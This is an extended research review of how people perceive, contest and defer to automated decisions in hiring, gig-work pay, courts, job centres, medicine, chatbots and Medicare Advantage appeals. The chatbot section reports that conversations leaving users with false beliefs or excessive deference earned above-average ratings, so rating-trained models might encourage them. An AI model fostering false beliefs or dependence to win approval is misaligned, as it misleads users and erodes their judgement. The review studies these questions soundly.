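The RAND survey suggests how someone can distrust an algorithm and yet be less outraged by it than by a person. Respondents mainly doubted the AI's accuracy. Nearly 80% agreed that it might not identify the best candidates, compared with 60% for human recruiters. They did not see it as more prejudiced. Among those who thought the hiring process unfair, 63% suspected the AI of bias against certain groups and 73% suspected the human recruiters. Asked to compare the two in general, most respondents thought humans were more accurate and algorithms less biased.

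People therefore seem to regard a bad automated decision as a malfunction more than an insult. They might distrust a ticket machine that often swallows coins without thinking that it means them harm. The studies also differed in what they asked participants to judge. Participants in the RAND study judged whether the process was good, while Bigman and colleagues told theirs that discrimination had occurred, so they mainly had motive left to judge. The experiment that twice measured outrage at AeonTech found both reactions in the same people, who disliked the use of an algorithm from the start but reacted less strongly when it discriminated.

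Choi and Chao found in *For Me or Against Me?* that people accepted unfavourable decisions more readily from an AI than from a human, because they presumed that the AI was fair. This directly conflicts with the RAND results on fairness. The results may differ because the situations did, since people's opinions of algorithms vary a great deal with the kind of decision. A person who assumes that software treats everyone alike may accept a refusal until she learns that the software made a mistake.

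Distrust and weak outrage could have opposite effects on whether people contest a decision. Someone who thinks that algorithms often make mistakes should expect a better chance of winning an appeal. But anger can make people pursue a case that isn't worth the money. The driver who could regain €400 by spending €60 worth of time should not appeal if she puts her chance of winning at 10%. If she is furious with a manager, making him answer for the decision might be worth another €25 to her, so she appeals. If she is only annoyed with a program, challenging it might be worth another €10, so she doesn't. Weak outrage would then matter most when losses are small and appeals are unlikely to succeed, while people who had lost a livelihood would probably appeal either way.

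### One decision or many

None of these experiments followed people through a long series of adverse automated decisions. The RAND survey comes closest, because it randomly assigned respondents to read about either human recruiters or an AI before the second case. Of those who had first read about an AI, 74% thought the AI's benefits decision in the second case was unfair, compared with 65% of those who had first read about human recruiters. Respondents who read about two AI decisions also had a less favourable opinion of algorithms in general.

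This is the opposite of habituation, at least over a few minutes. It is only weak evidence about what happens over years, because people who read two stories in one sitting are likely to compare them and have nothing at stake. Reactions could sharpen at first and fade later. Whether people who work with algorithms come to rely on them more is a separate question, since they can see how often the advice is right.

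Zhang and colleagues also provide limited evidence about change over time. They ran experiment 2a a year before the release of ChatGPT and experiment 2b a year after it. Many people became familiar with AI in those two years, but the difference between the AI and human groups barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.2 percentage points. If familiarity with AI steadily weakened people's reactions to unfair treatment by it, the gap should have grown. But the two experiments had different participants, and using a chatbot is not the same as receiving unfair decisions from one.

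A difference within a single session can therefore explain why people might contest automated decisions less from the outset, but it cannot show that they contest less as the decisions accumulate. To test that, researchers would have to give the same people several unfair decisions over weeks or months, some from a human and some from an AI, with a real chance to appeal each time. If appeals fell equally for human and AI decisions, people would probably be tired of appealing. A steeper fall for AI decisions would be evidence of adaptation to automated decisions in particular.

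Outrage across society could decline even if nobody adapted. In the main hiring experiment, outrage at discrimination averaged 73 when a human was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. At those levels, average outrage would be about 72 if humans screened 90% of applicants and algorithms 10%. If the proportions were reversed, it would fall to about 62, even though people reacted to each kind of decision as they did before. Someone who compared surveys from before and after such a shift might conclude that people had got used to algorithms.

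That calculation depends on people knowing that an algorithm made the decision. The researchers told participants in these experiments, but Treyger and colleagues note that employers rarely tell candidates why they were turned down. A candidate who wrongly assumes that a recruiter rejected her may be as angry as if one had, and may direct her complaint at someone who never saw her application.

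## Whether people can see the decisions made about them

Visibility is how well people can tell whether a decision has been made about them, who or what made it, and on what grounds. A job candidate who blames a recruiter for a program's decision still knows that she was turned down. Other people subject to automated decisions often know even less.

Sometimes people don't know whether a decision was made about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 15 Uber drivers in the UK, some of whom suspected that the app sent them less work after they had refused jobs. One said that when no jobs come through after two refusals, a driver's instinct is to wonder whether the system is ignoring him and to take the next job "whether it suits me or not". The driver can't tell whether the software passed him over or there were no passengers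 nearby, so he has nothing to appeal, and he complies in case his suspicion is right.

Other people know about the decision but not that software made it. They may blame the wrong party or overlook a legal right. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, so an applicant who thinks a bank clerk refused her loan has no reason to invoke it.

Even someone who knows that a program rejected her application may not know why. If a bank has recorded her income as €3,000 a year instead of €30,000, she would probably win an appeal once she saw the figure. Without seeing it, she can only ask the bank to reconsider.

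In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, people cannot name a harm they don't know about, cannot blame software if they think a person made the decision, and struggle to make a claim without knowing the grounds for the decision. A letter stating that an algorithm made the decision would let the applicant blame the algorithm but would not give her an argument against the decision.

### Awareness of algorithms

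*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews with 40 Facebook users, 62.5% of whom did not know that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. The researchers built a tool called FeedVis that showed participants how their usual feed differed from an unfiltered one. Those who had not known about the algorithm were at first surprised and angry, and participants were most upset when posts from close friends and family were missing.

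Participants had often noticed that they saw little of a friend on Facebook and wrongly concluded that the friend had chosen to leave them out. Because they blamed the friend, their earlier silence towards Facebook did not show that they approved of the algorithm or had got used to it. The anger did not last, however, and by the end of the study participants were mostly satisfied with their feeds.

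In *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, Gran, Booth and Bucher sorted internet users in Norway into six groups: the unaware, the uncertain, the affirmative, the neutral, the sceptical and the critical. An affirmative user has an opinion of the algorithm and an unaware user does not, but if neither complains, the platform cannot tell them apart. Gran and colleagues also asked whether differences in awareness amount to a new digital divide. Eder and Sjøvaag (2024) take up the same concern about unequal awareness and knowledge of AI in *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide*. If such a divide exists, the people who complain about algorithms will not be representative of the people affected by them.

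More recent figures are higher, though they come from different questions. In an online experiment about loans, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 72% of the 267 people analysed had heard of or experienced an algorithm making such decisions. These were internet users, 60% of them with a degree, so the figure does not show that the general public has become more aware since 2015. An applicant also can't tell whether an algorithm refused her just from knowing that banks use them.

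Awareness does not always lead to action either. In a survey of young adults in the United States, *When knowing more means doing less* found that those who knew more about social media algorithms worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles, but were less likely to correct misinformation or engage with opposing views. They may have felt they had little influence over the algorithms, which would fit resignation. But people who already felt powerless might also have read more about how platforms work. Correcting a stranger's post is also different from appealing a decision about oneself.

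### What Uber drivers could no longer see

Uber drivers in the UK used to know how the company calculated their pay. A fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept 20% of it, later 25%. In February 2023 the company announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system across the UK. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

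Drivers also could no longer check Uber's share of the fare. The company removed passengers' fares from the weekly earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver who had asked learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford spent two years working with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024.

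| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it does not, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for that time, although in 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that it is working time.

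Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay across the 114 fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. This is a smaller drop than the 14% that Binns and colleagues' figures show for all drivers, although they describe it as larger.

Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable. The mean did stay at 25%, but Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and a smaller share of cheap ones. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, for example, the average of the two shares is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%. On some real trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its revenue per driver hour, after the driver's pay, was 38% higher from March 2023 to October 2024 than from January 2020 to February 2022, though general inflation may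 account for part of that rise.

Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average share for each week. This helps, but drivers still cannot see the split on the trip they want to dispute.

Drivers' experience also became less useful for a while. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and tested how well they predicted pay the next year. They scored the models with *R*², where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, but one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could have learned the new patterns eventually.

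The collapse in 2023 is hard to interpret because a model trained on trips from 2017 still scored 0.79 for 2023. If dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless, the older model should have failed too. Some of the failure may come from the 2022 records, because in February of that year the meaning of the fare field changed and the commission charges disappeared.

The 258 drivers in the audit are a small fraction of about 100,000 in the UK, and they volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Uber's larger and more variable share follows directly from the new pricing system. But passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed during the same months, so the audit cannot show how much of the fall in pay the new system caused.

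### Getting the records back

The researchers obtained the hidden fares through data subject access requests, which let people in the UK and EU demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to make the requests for them. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number linking a passenger's fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers had to match the two by timestamp. They could not calculate Uber's share for about a year from February 2022 because the field that had held the passenger's fare contained something else.

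A single driver could hardly have done this work, and one driver's records would not have revealed the pattern across trips. Getting platforms to respond often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A legal right to data made the grounds for pay partly visible again, but only because an organisation used it on behalf of many people.

When drivers gained information, some of them and their allies used it. Worker Info Exchange now uses the results in its campaigns. In the United States, a similar project called FairFare collected drivers' records to estimate Uber's share, and it influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

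The workshop drivers lacked this information and distrusted Uber, which they suspected of hiding a larger commission. One had challenged the company over the gap between the fare and the driver's pay. By this driver's account, Uber replied that anyone who takes a trip at the price shown has accepted it, and then shut the complaint down. Another said that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". These drivers still objected, but they lacked evidence and a hearing.

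However, those drivers remembered the old system, and drivers who joined after 2023 have never seen a passenger's fare in their weekly report. La Boétie would expect the newcomers to miss this information less. Researchers could compare the two groups, but they would have to account for pay. Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who joined before it, and might complain less for that reason.

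### Explaining a court's decision

If people were given the grounds for a decision from the start, they might have less reason to contest it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. One group read a general explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. All participants rated their intention to appeal on a scale from one to seven.

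| Explanation | Average intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached the recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations lowered the intention to appeal by 15% to 18%, but average intention stayed above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people still leaned towards appealing. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

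The general description worked almost as well as the specific one, although it could not have told participants whether the court had decided their own case correctly. It might have persuaded them that the AI was usually reliable, which is a reason to expect an appeal to fail. But the researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can treat someone respectfully and still rule wrongly.

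Nobody in the study had lost a real case. Real litigants may be angrier, have more to lose and know facts that the explanation leaves out. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of how people were affected when AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their legal matters.

Other experiments suggest that courts can make AI seem fairer without giving people better grounds for a challenge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people, which compared decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. They tested whether this review makes algorithmic judging seem less unfair. An earlier article, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia), found that the perceived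 fairness gap between human and AI judges also narrows when the AI judge gives people a hearing and a decision they can interpret.

A hearing or a careful human review can reveal an error. But an observer can't tell whether the judge examined the recommendation or merely signed it, so people who trust the decision more because it has a judge's name on it may be relying on a review that never happened.

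### An explanation is not a say in the outcome

In an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, participants read about Kim, who applied online for a bank loan and was refused a few hours later. The researchers separately varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether she could contest the decision. They also varied whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Participants answered on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

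Explanations made people think that the bank had informed Kim fairly, and a right of appeal made them think the procedure was fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the results were the same whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. People's opinions of the procedure predicted their judgment of overall fairness more strongly than their opinions of the information did, so a bank that explains its refusals but hears no appeals would be improving the weaker predictor.

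On average, participants did not think Kim had a voice, even when Kim could appeal. The average score for voice was −1.84 without a right of appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. Scores for influence over the outcome were lower for both kinds of appeal, at −1.21 and −1.30. The right of appeal mainly raised agreement that Kim could have the decision corrected, which is close to what the scenario had just told participants.

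Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation, 51 asked for more information about the process or the algorithm. Others worried that extra detail would make the explanation harder to understand. Across the whole experiment, 47 people wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a human.

Yurrita Semperena (2025) did find, in later work for the doctoral dissertation *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, that human involvement makes decisions seem fairer. How much it helps depends on who the person is, what kind of model they use and where its data come from, which may explain why a brief mention of oversight had no effect on opinions of Kim's loan. Interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals also showed that people rely on officials and third parties to understand and challenge decisions, as the Uber drivers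 relied on Worker Info Exchange.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on contesting decisions to remove social media content. None of the appeal designs tested made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made people feel more in control.

The two experiments need not conflict, because Kim's judges read that a right of appeal existed, while the participants studied by Vaccaro and colleagues wrote appeals. Besides disputing the decision, those participants objected to the purpose of moderating content, to automation itself, and to the system's inconsistency. They could not raise these objections on a form limited to whether the platform misapplied a rule. Users whose accounts Instagram or TikTok had removed made similar complaints in interviews for *'Dysfunctional'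 appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (2024). They found the appeals opaque and unjust, and transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers.

Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works. Diakopoulos drew the same distinction with the example of the refused loan. An applicant who thinks the bank shouldn't use her postcode at all needs to know why the bank considers that acceptable, and then needs someone with the authority to disagree with its reasons.

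### Informed or merely quieted

Explanations may have lowered the intention to appeal in the Dublin study by helping people recognise sound rulings, which would spare them hopeless appeals. Or the explanations may have reassured people whether or not the ruling was sound, in which case some people with a good case would not appeal.

Both readings are plausible, and the study cannot show which is right because it did not vary whether the ruling was correct. The second is hard to dismiss, given the small difference between the general and the specific explanation and the role of respect. A wrong ruling can also come with good-sounding reasons. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, the legal scholar Oisin Suttle describes a simulated contest, based on evidence from real cases, in which the arguments put to AI models substantially shaped their legal conclusions.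 A model misled by a skilled advocate could presumably repeat the advocate's argument as its explanation.

An experiment that varied both the explanation and the correctness of the ruling would separate the two readings. The numbers below are invented and assume 900 correct rulings and 100 wrong ones. In the "Informs" row, people use the explanation to judge their own case. In the "Quiets" row, the explanation makes everyone less likely to appeal.

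| Effect of the explanation | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 500 |
| Informs | 180 (20%) | 80 (80%) | 260 |
| Quiets | 234 (26%) | 26 (26%) | 260 |

Appeals fall from 500 to 260 in both cases, so a court that counted only the total would report the same success. But 80 of the 100 people with a wrong ruling appeal in one case, and only 26 do in the other. The result could also be mixed, if appeals against wrong rulings fall by less than appeals against correct ones. The court would then waste less time, but more of the people it had wronged would go without a remedy.

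A fair test would give participants a real stake and enough information to catch errors. For example, they could submit receipts for a small payment, and the program would misread some of them. Each participant could pay 50 pence to appeal and recover £5 if the program had made a mistake. Some would receive no explanation, some an accurate one listing the figures the program had used, and some a courteous message with no information about their case. If the courteous message reduced appeals against wrong decisions as much as the accurate explanation did, people would be responding to its courtesy.

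The same experiment could test for adaptation if each participant went through five decisions, one of them wrong. Some would get the wrong decision first, and others would get it last, after four correct decisions with accurate explanations. If the second group appealed less often, the researchers could check who in that group had opened the fifth explanation. That would help distinguish people who had stopped reading the explanations from those who had read the fifth one and trusted the program anyway.

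## Whether people who use algorithms stop overruling them

Someone can often object to a wrong decision before it reaches the person it affects. A job-centre counsellor, a judge or a doctor, for example, may see an algorithm's recommendation first and can overrule it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls this human oversight a fundamental safeguard and finds that neither law does enough to ensure its quality.

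Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and officials catch 40 of the errors. The other 60 reach the people concerned, and if one in ten appeals, there are six appeals. If the officials grow less attentive and catch only five errors, 95 wrong decisions go out and lead to nine or ten appeals. The extra appeals could correct at most four of the 35 additional errors. The share of people who appeal has stayed the same, so it would be hard to tell from appeal records that the officials' checks had failed.

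### Polish counsellors who rarely said no

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers. The program then combined them with data such as age and education to calculate a score. About a third of people were given the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they had no right to appeal. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

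Despite what looks like almost complete deference, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to overrule the program and had been willing to. Both figures can be true because each counsellor handled many cases. One who profiled 500 people and overruled the program three times would be close to the average.

Overruling also took time and carried some risk. The counsellor had to type a justification, the ministry could inspect it, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and 69% of profiling interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less.

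Counsellors had more freedom when they entered the answers. The program's list of 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, or asked further questions until another reason on the list seemed to fit. Steering the score in this way influenced the outcome, but the records show no override. In later work, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and sometimes worked around it instead. Scott described similar tactics among peasants and slaves. The counsellors did not always use theirs to help people. One tactic was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their answers.

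*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a German internet research institute, describes many clerks who treated the computer's profile of an unemployed person as the final decision. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted it to what the person wanted.

The program's accuracy is a poor explanation for this deference. The ministry had set the scoring to divide people in fixed proportions, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, without statistical analysis of what help they needed or how likely they were to find work. In a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, reported in Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Staff who complied with a program they thought useless had not rationalized it. They were more likely avoiding the trouble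 of overruling it, or had given up trying to change the result.

The override rate is therefore weak evidence about adaptation, and it was measured only once, early on. A later count put corrections at under 4% of cases, which is still low, but overrides could have become several times more common by then. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became routine over time. That would fit habituation, but people also rush through a questionnaire when they see no point in it.

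Many unemployed people complained about their profiles under administrative law, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Others found the questions online and chose answers that would put them in the third profile, so that the job centre would leave them alone. The government abolished profiling in June 2019, a year after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parts of it were unconstitutional.

### Kentucky judges who returned to old habits

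Judges in Kentucky moved away from an algorithm over time. A 2011 state law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, although the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the following years, they drifted back to their earlier habits.

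The judges responded less to the scores the more they used them. If using an algorithm steadily wore down people's independence, they should have followed the scores more closely each year. They may have got used to the advice and stopped noticing it. They may also have decided that the scores were not much use, or feared being blamed if they released someone who then committed a crime.

The Kentucky judges were not necessarily a better safeguard than the Polish counsellors. A judge who ignores every score avoids passing on the algorithm's mistakes but also gets no benefit when it is right. The law was also meant to change the judges' old habits.

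The two groups worked under very different conditions. Judges have independent authority and long practice in deciding without a score, while the counsellors had to justify overrides in writing, and the ministry could read their reasons. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish scheme, argues that research on overreliance has focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected such conditions. It identifies influences from policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. The ministry could have tested one of these influences by dropping the written justification in half of the job centres. A rise in overrides there would have shown that the requirement discouraged counsellors from overriding.

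### Delegating more after seeing the results

People in an experiment don't have to worry about a ministry. In *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022) asked 474 people to bet on which crowdfunding projects would reach their funding goal. In each of seven rounds, participants either divided 120 points among three projects themselves or let an algorithm do it, and they earned money for correct bets. The algorithm had correctly predicted the outcome of about 90% of the projects used to build it. After every round, participants learned what they had won and how the algorithm would have done.

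| Group | Decisions delegated in rounds 1 and 2 | Decisions delegated in rounds 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No special conditions | 50% | 67% |
| Paid a fee to use the algorithm | 33% | 51% |
| Received a bonus for using it | 60% | 73% |
| Could slightly adjust its choices | 58% | 74% |
| Read that earlier users had done well with it | 73% | 77% |

Delegation rose significantly in every group except the last, which had started high. Delegation dipped in the fourth round, after participants first saw the algorithm make mistakes. The odds that someone would delegate, adjusted for earlier choices and winnings, rose by about 31% with each round and were about 36% lower just after an error.

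This is better evidence than the advice-channel model, which assumes that use deepens reliance. But the session took about 15 minutes, and delegating was less work than studying three projects, so some participants may have delegated more towards the end because they were tired or wanted to finish.

Reliance does not always grow. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), participants played rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds. In some sets they made a provisional choice, received advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play, and then decided whether to switch. They often used the advice too little, particularly if it had been wrong early on, and came to rely on it more if it had been right early on.

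Players who accepted advice reacted differently depending on the result, but those who rejected it became consistently more likely to reject it again. Overruling can evidently become a habit too, and something similar may have happened in Kentucky. Gill and colleagues also cite an experiment in which bad advice from an algorithm reduced people's confidence in themselves as well as in the algorithm. An official who has followed a bad recommendation might feel less able to overrule the next one, even while trusting the program less.

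### Performance without the help

People can overrule an algorithm for good reasons only if they can see that it is wrong, and they may lose that ability if they always work with its help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to flag suspicious growths on the video. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

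Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the fall may have other causes. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first. Unless the AI was useless or harmful, something besides the doctors' skill had probably changed, such as the mix of patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real decline within three months would more likely reflect reduced attention than forgotten knowledge.

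A randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey gives firmer evidence, though it studied learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some students practise mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without the chatbot, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

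The students had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, and the same could happen in an organisation. Experienced caseworkers might keep recognising a program's mistakes for years, while recruits who have always worked with it never learn to. The ability to overrule it would disappear as people retired, much as La Boétie thought the memory of freedom disappeared. Neither study measured overruling directly, but a doctor who has stopped looking beyond the growths the software marks can't correct it when it misses one.

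### Handing personal judgements to a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot for advice are also users who can reject what it tells them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often they might be giving up too much of their own judgement. The researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used 1.5 million consumer conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks:

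- The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
- The user was leaving moral judgements to the AI.
- The user was handing over decisions or actions that depended on personal values.

They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of a human's, although that is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

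Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked the AI at every step what to write to a romantic interest, and appeared to send its messages almost unchanged. Users seldom pushed back, but did so more often when the AI told them what to do than when it judged people's character.

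Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will report them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample. The researchers also could not follow individuals, so they do not know whether a person defers more after many conversations.

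Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs also scored above average, while those in which they had acted on the AI's words, and often regretted it, scored below. People cannot complain about a false belief while they still hold it, which is the problem of naming that Felstiner and colleagues described. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm, and a company that trained its models on ratings alone might encourage it. In a test with 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such responses.

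### When deferring makes sense

Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, and they think people can lose a skill without losing power. Someone who has GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars and still get where they want to go. Similarly, officials who defer to a program that is more accurate than they are may serve the public well.

A fall in overrides is not always a warning sign, because officials sometimes reverse correct decisions. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of them wrong, and an official reverses 60. If 40 of those 60 were wrong, the official corrects 40 errors and introduces 20, so the total number of errors falls to 80. If only 20 were wrong, the total rises to 120. The override rate is 6% in both cases, but in the second there would be 20 fewer errors if the official had reversed nothing.

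But the official needs some way to know how accurate the program is. Participants in Freisinger and colleagues' study saw the program's results after every round. The Polish counsellors could not easily learn whether their program had put someone in the wrong profile, because a person who is refused training cannot show that it would have helped. A program can be better than people on average and still fail on unusual cases, such as an applicant whose main problem is not on the list, so a person who defers to it on ordinary cases and looks closely at unusual ones is relying on it sensibly.

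People are justified in relying on a system when they have good evidence that it does better than they would on the kind of case in front of them, and when they still reject output they can see is wrong. People have lost ability when they can no longer recognise errors that they, or others in the same job, used to recognise, even with enough time and no penalty for speaking up. The loss matters if nobody else can catch those errors or take over when the system fails.

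An agency could tell these apart by planting errors in a few files each year and withdrawing those files before anyone acts on them. It would count how many of the errors its staff overruled in their normal work, then give the same people similar files with plenty of time and a promise that nobody would hold their answers against them.

| What has happened | Planted errors overruled at work | Planted errors spotted with time and no penalty | Correct recommendations overruled |
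|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance has become better judged | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Staff have lost ability | Falling | Falling | Could go either way |
| Pressure or resignation keeps staff quiet | Falling | Steady | Probably falling |

The Polish counsellors would probably fall in the last row, since many disliked the program and some knew how to get round it. New recruits would need a comparison group trained without the software, because their scores would not show a decline if they had never been higher.

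## Appeal records in health insurance and on online platforms

When officials let a wrong decision through, the person affected can still appeal. Some American health insurers and the large online platforms in Europe have to publish figures on how often people appeal. These figures cover millions of decisions over several years, so they can help show whether people are contesting a smaller share of them, though they don't measure what people think.

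### Medicare Advantage from 2019 to 2024

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now get their coverage from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. Before paying for expensive care such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, these insurers usually require the doctor to ask for approval, called prior authorization. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal to it.

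The health policy organisation KFF tracks these requests through data that insurers submit to the government. In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That gives roughly

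- 4,100,000 × 0.115 = 471,500 appeals,
- 471,500 × 0.807 = 380,500 reversals, and
- 4,100,000 − 471,500 = 3,628,500 denials that nobody challenged.

The table adds results from KFF's earlier analyses, which appear in WTOP (2025), Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*, and two American Hospital Association pieces, *Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests increase by 9 million in 3 years* and *KFF* (2025). It leaves out 2020, when insurers could suspend prior authorization because of the pandemic.

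| Year | Requests denied | Denials that led to an appeal | Appeals that succeeded at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.7% | 7.5% | over 80% |
| 2021 | 5.8% | 11% | 82% |
| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

The contest rate is low, but it rose by almost half between 2019 and 2021 and has stayed between about 10% and 12% since. Membership grew from 22 million to 33 million over the whole period, so per-member counts are also useful. In 2019 there were about 7 appeals and 89 unchallenged denials for every 1,000 members. By 2024 there were about 14 appeals and 110 unchallenged denials. Appeals per member roughly doubled, but unchallenged denials also rose because insurers were denying more requests per member.

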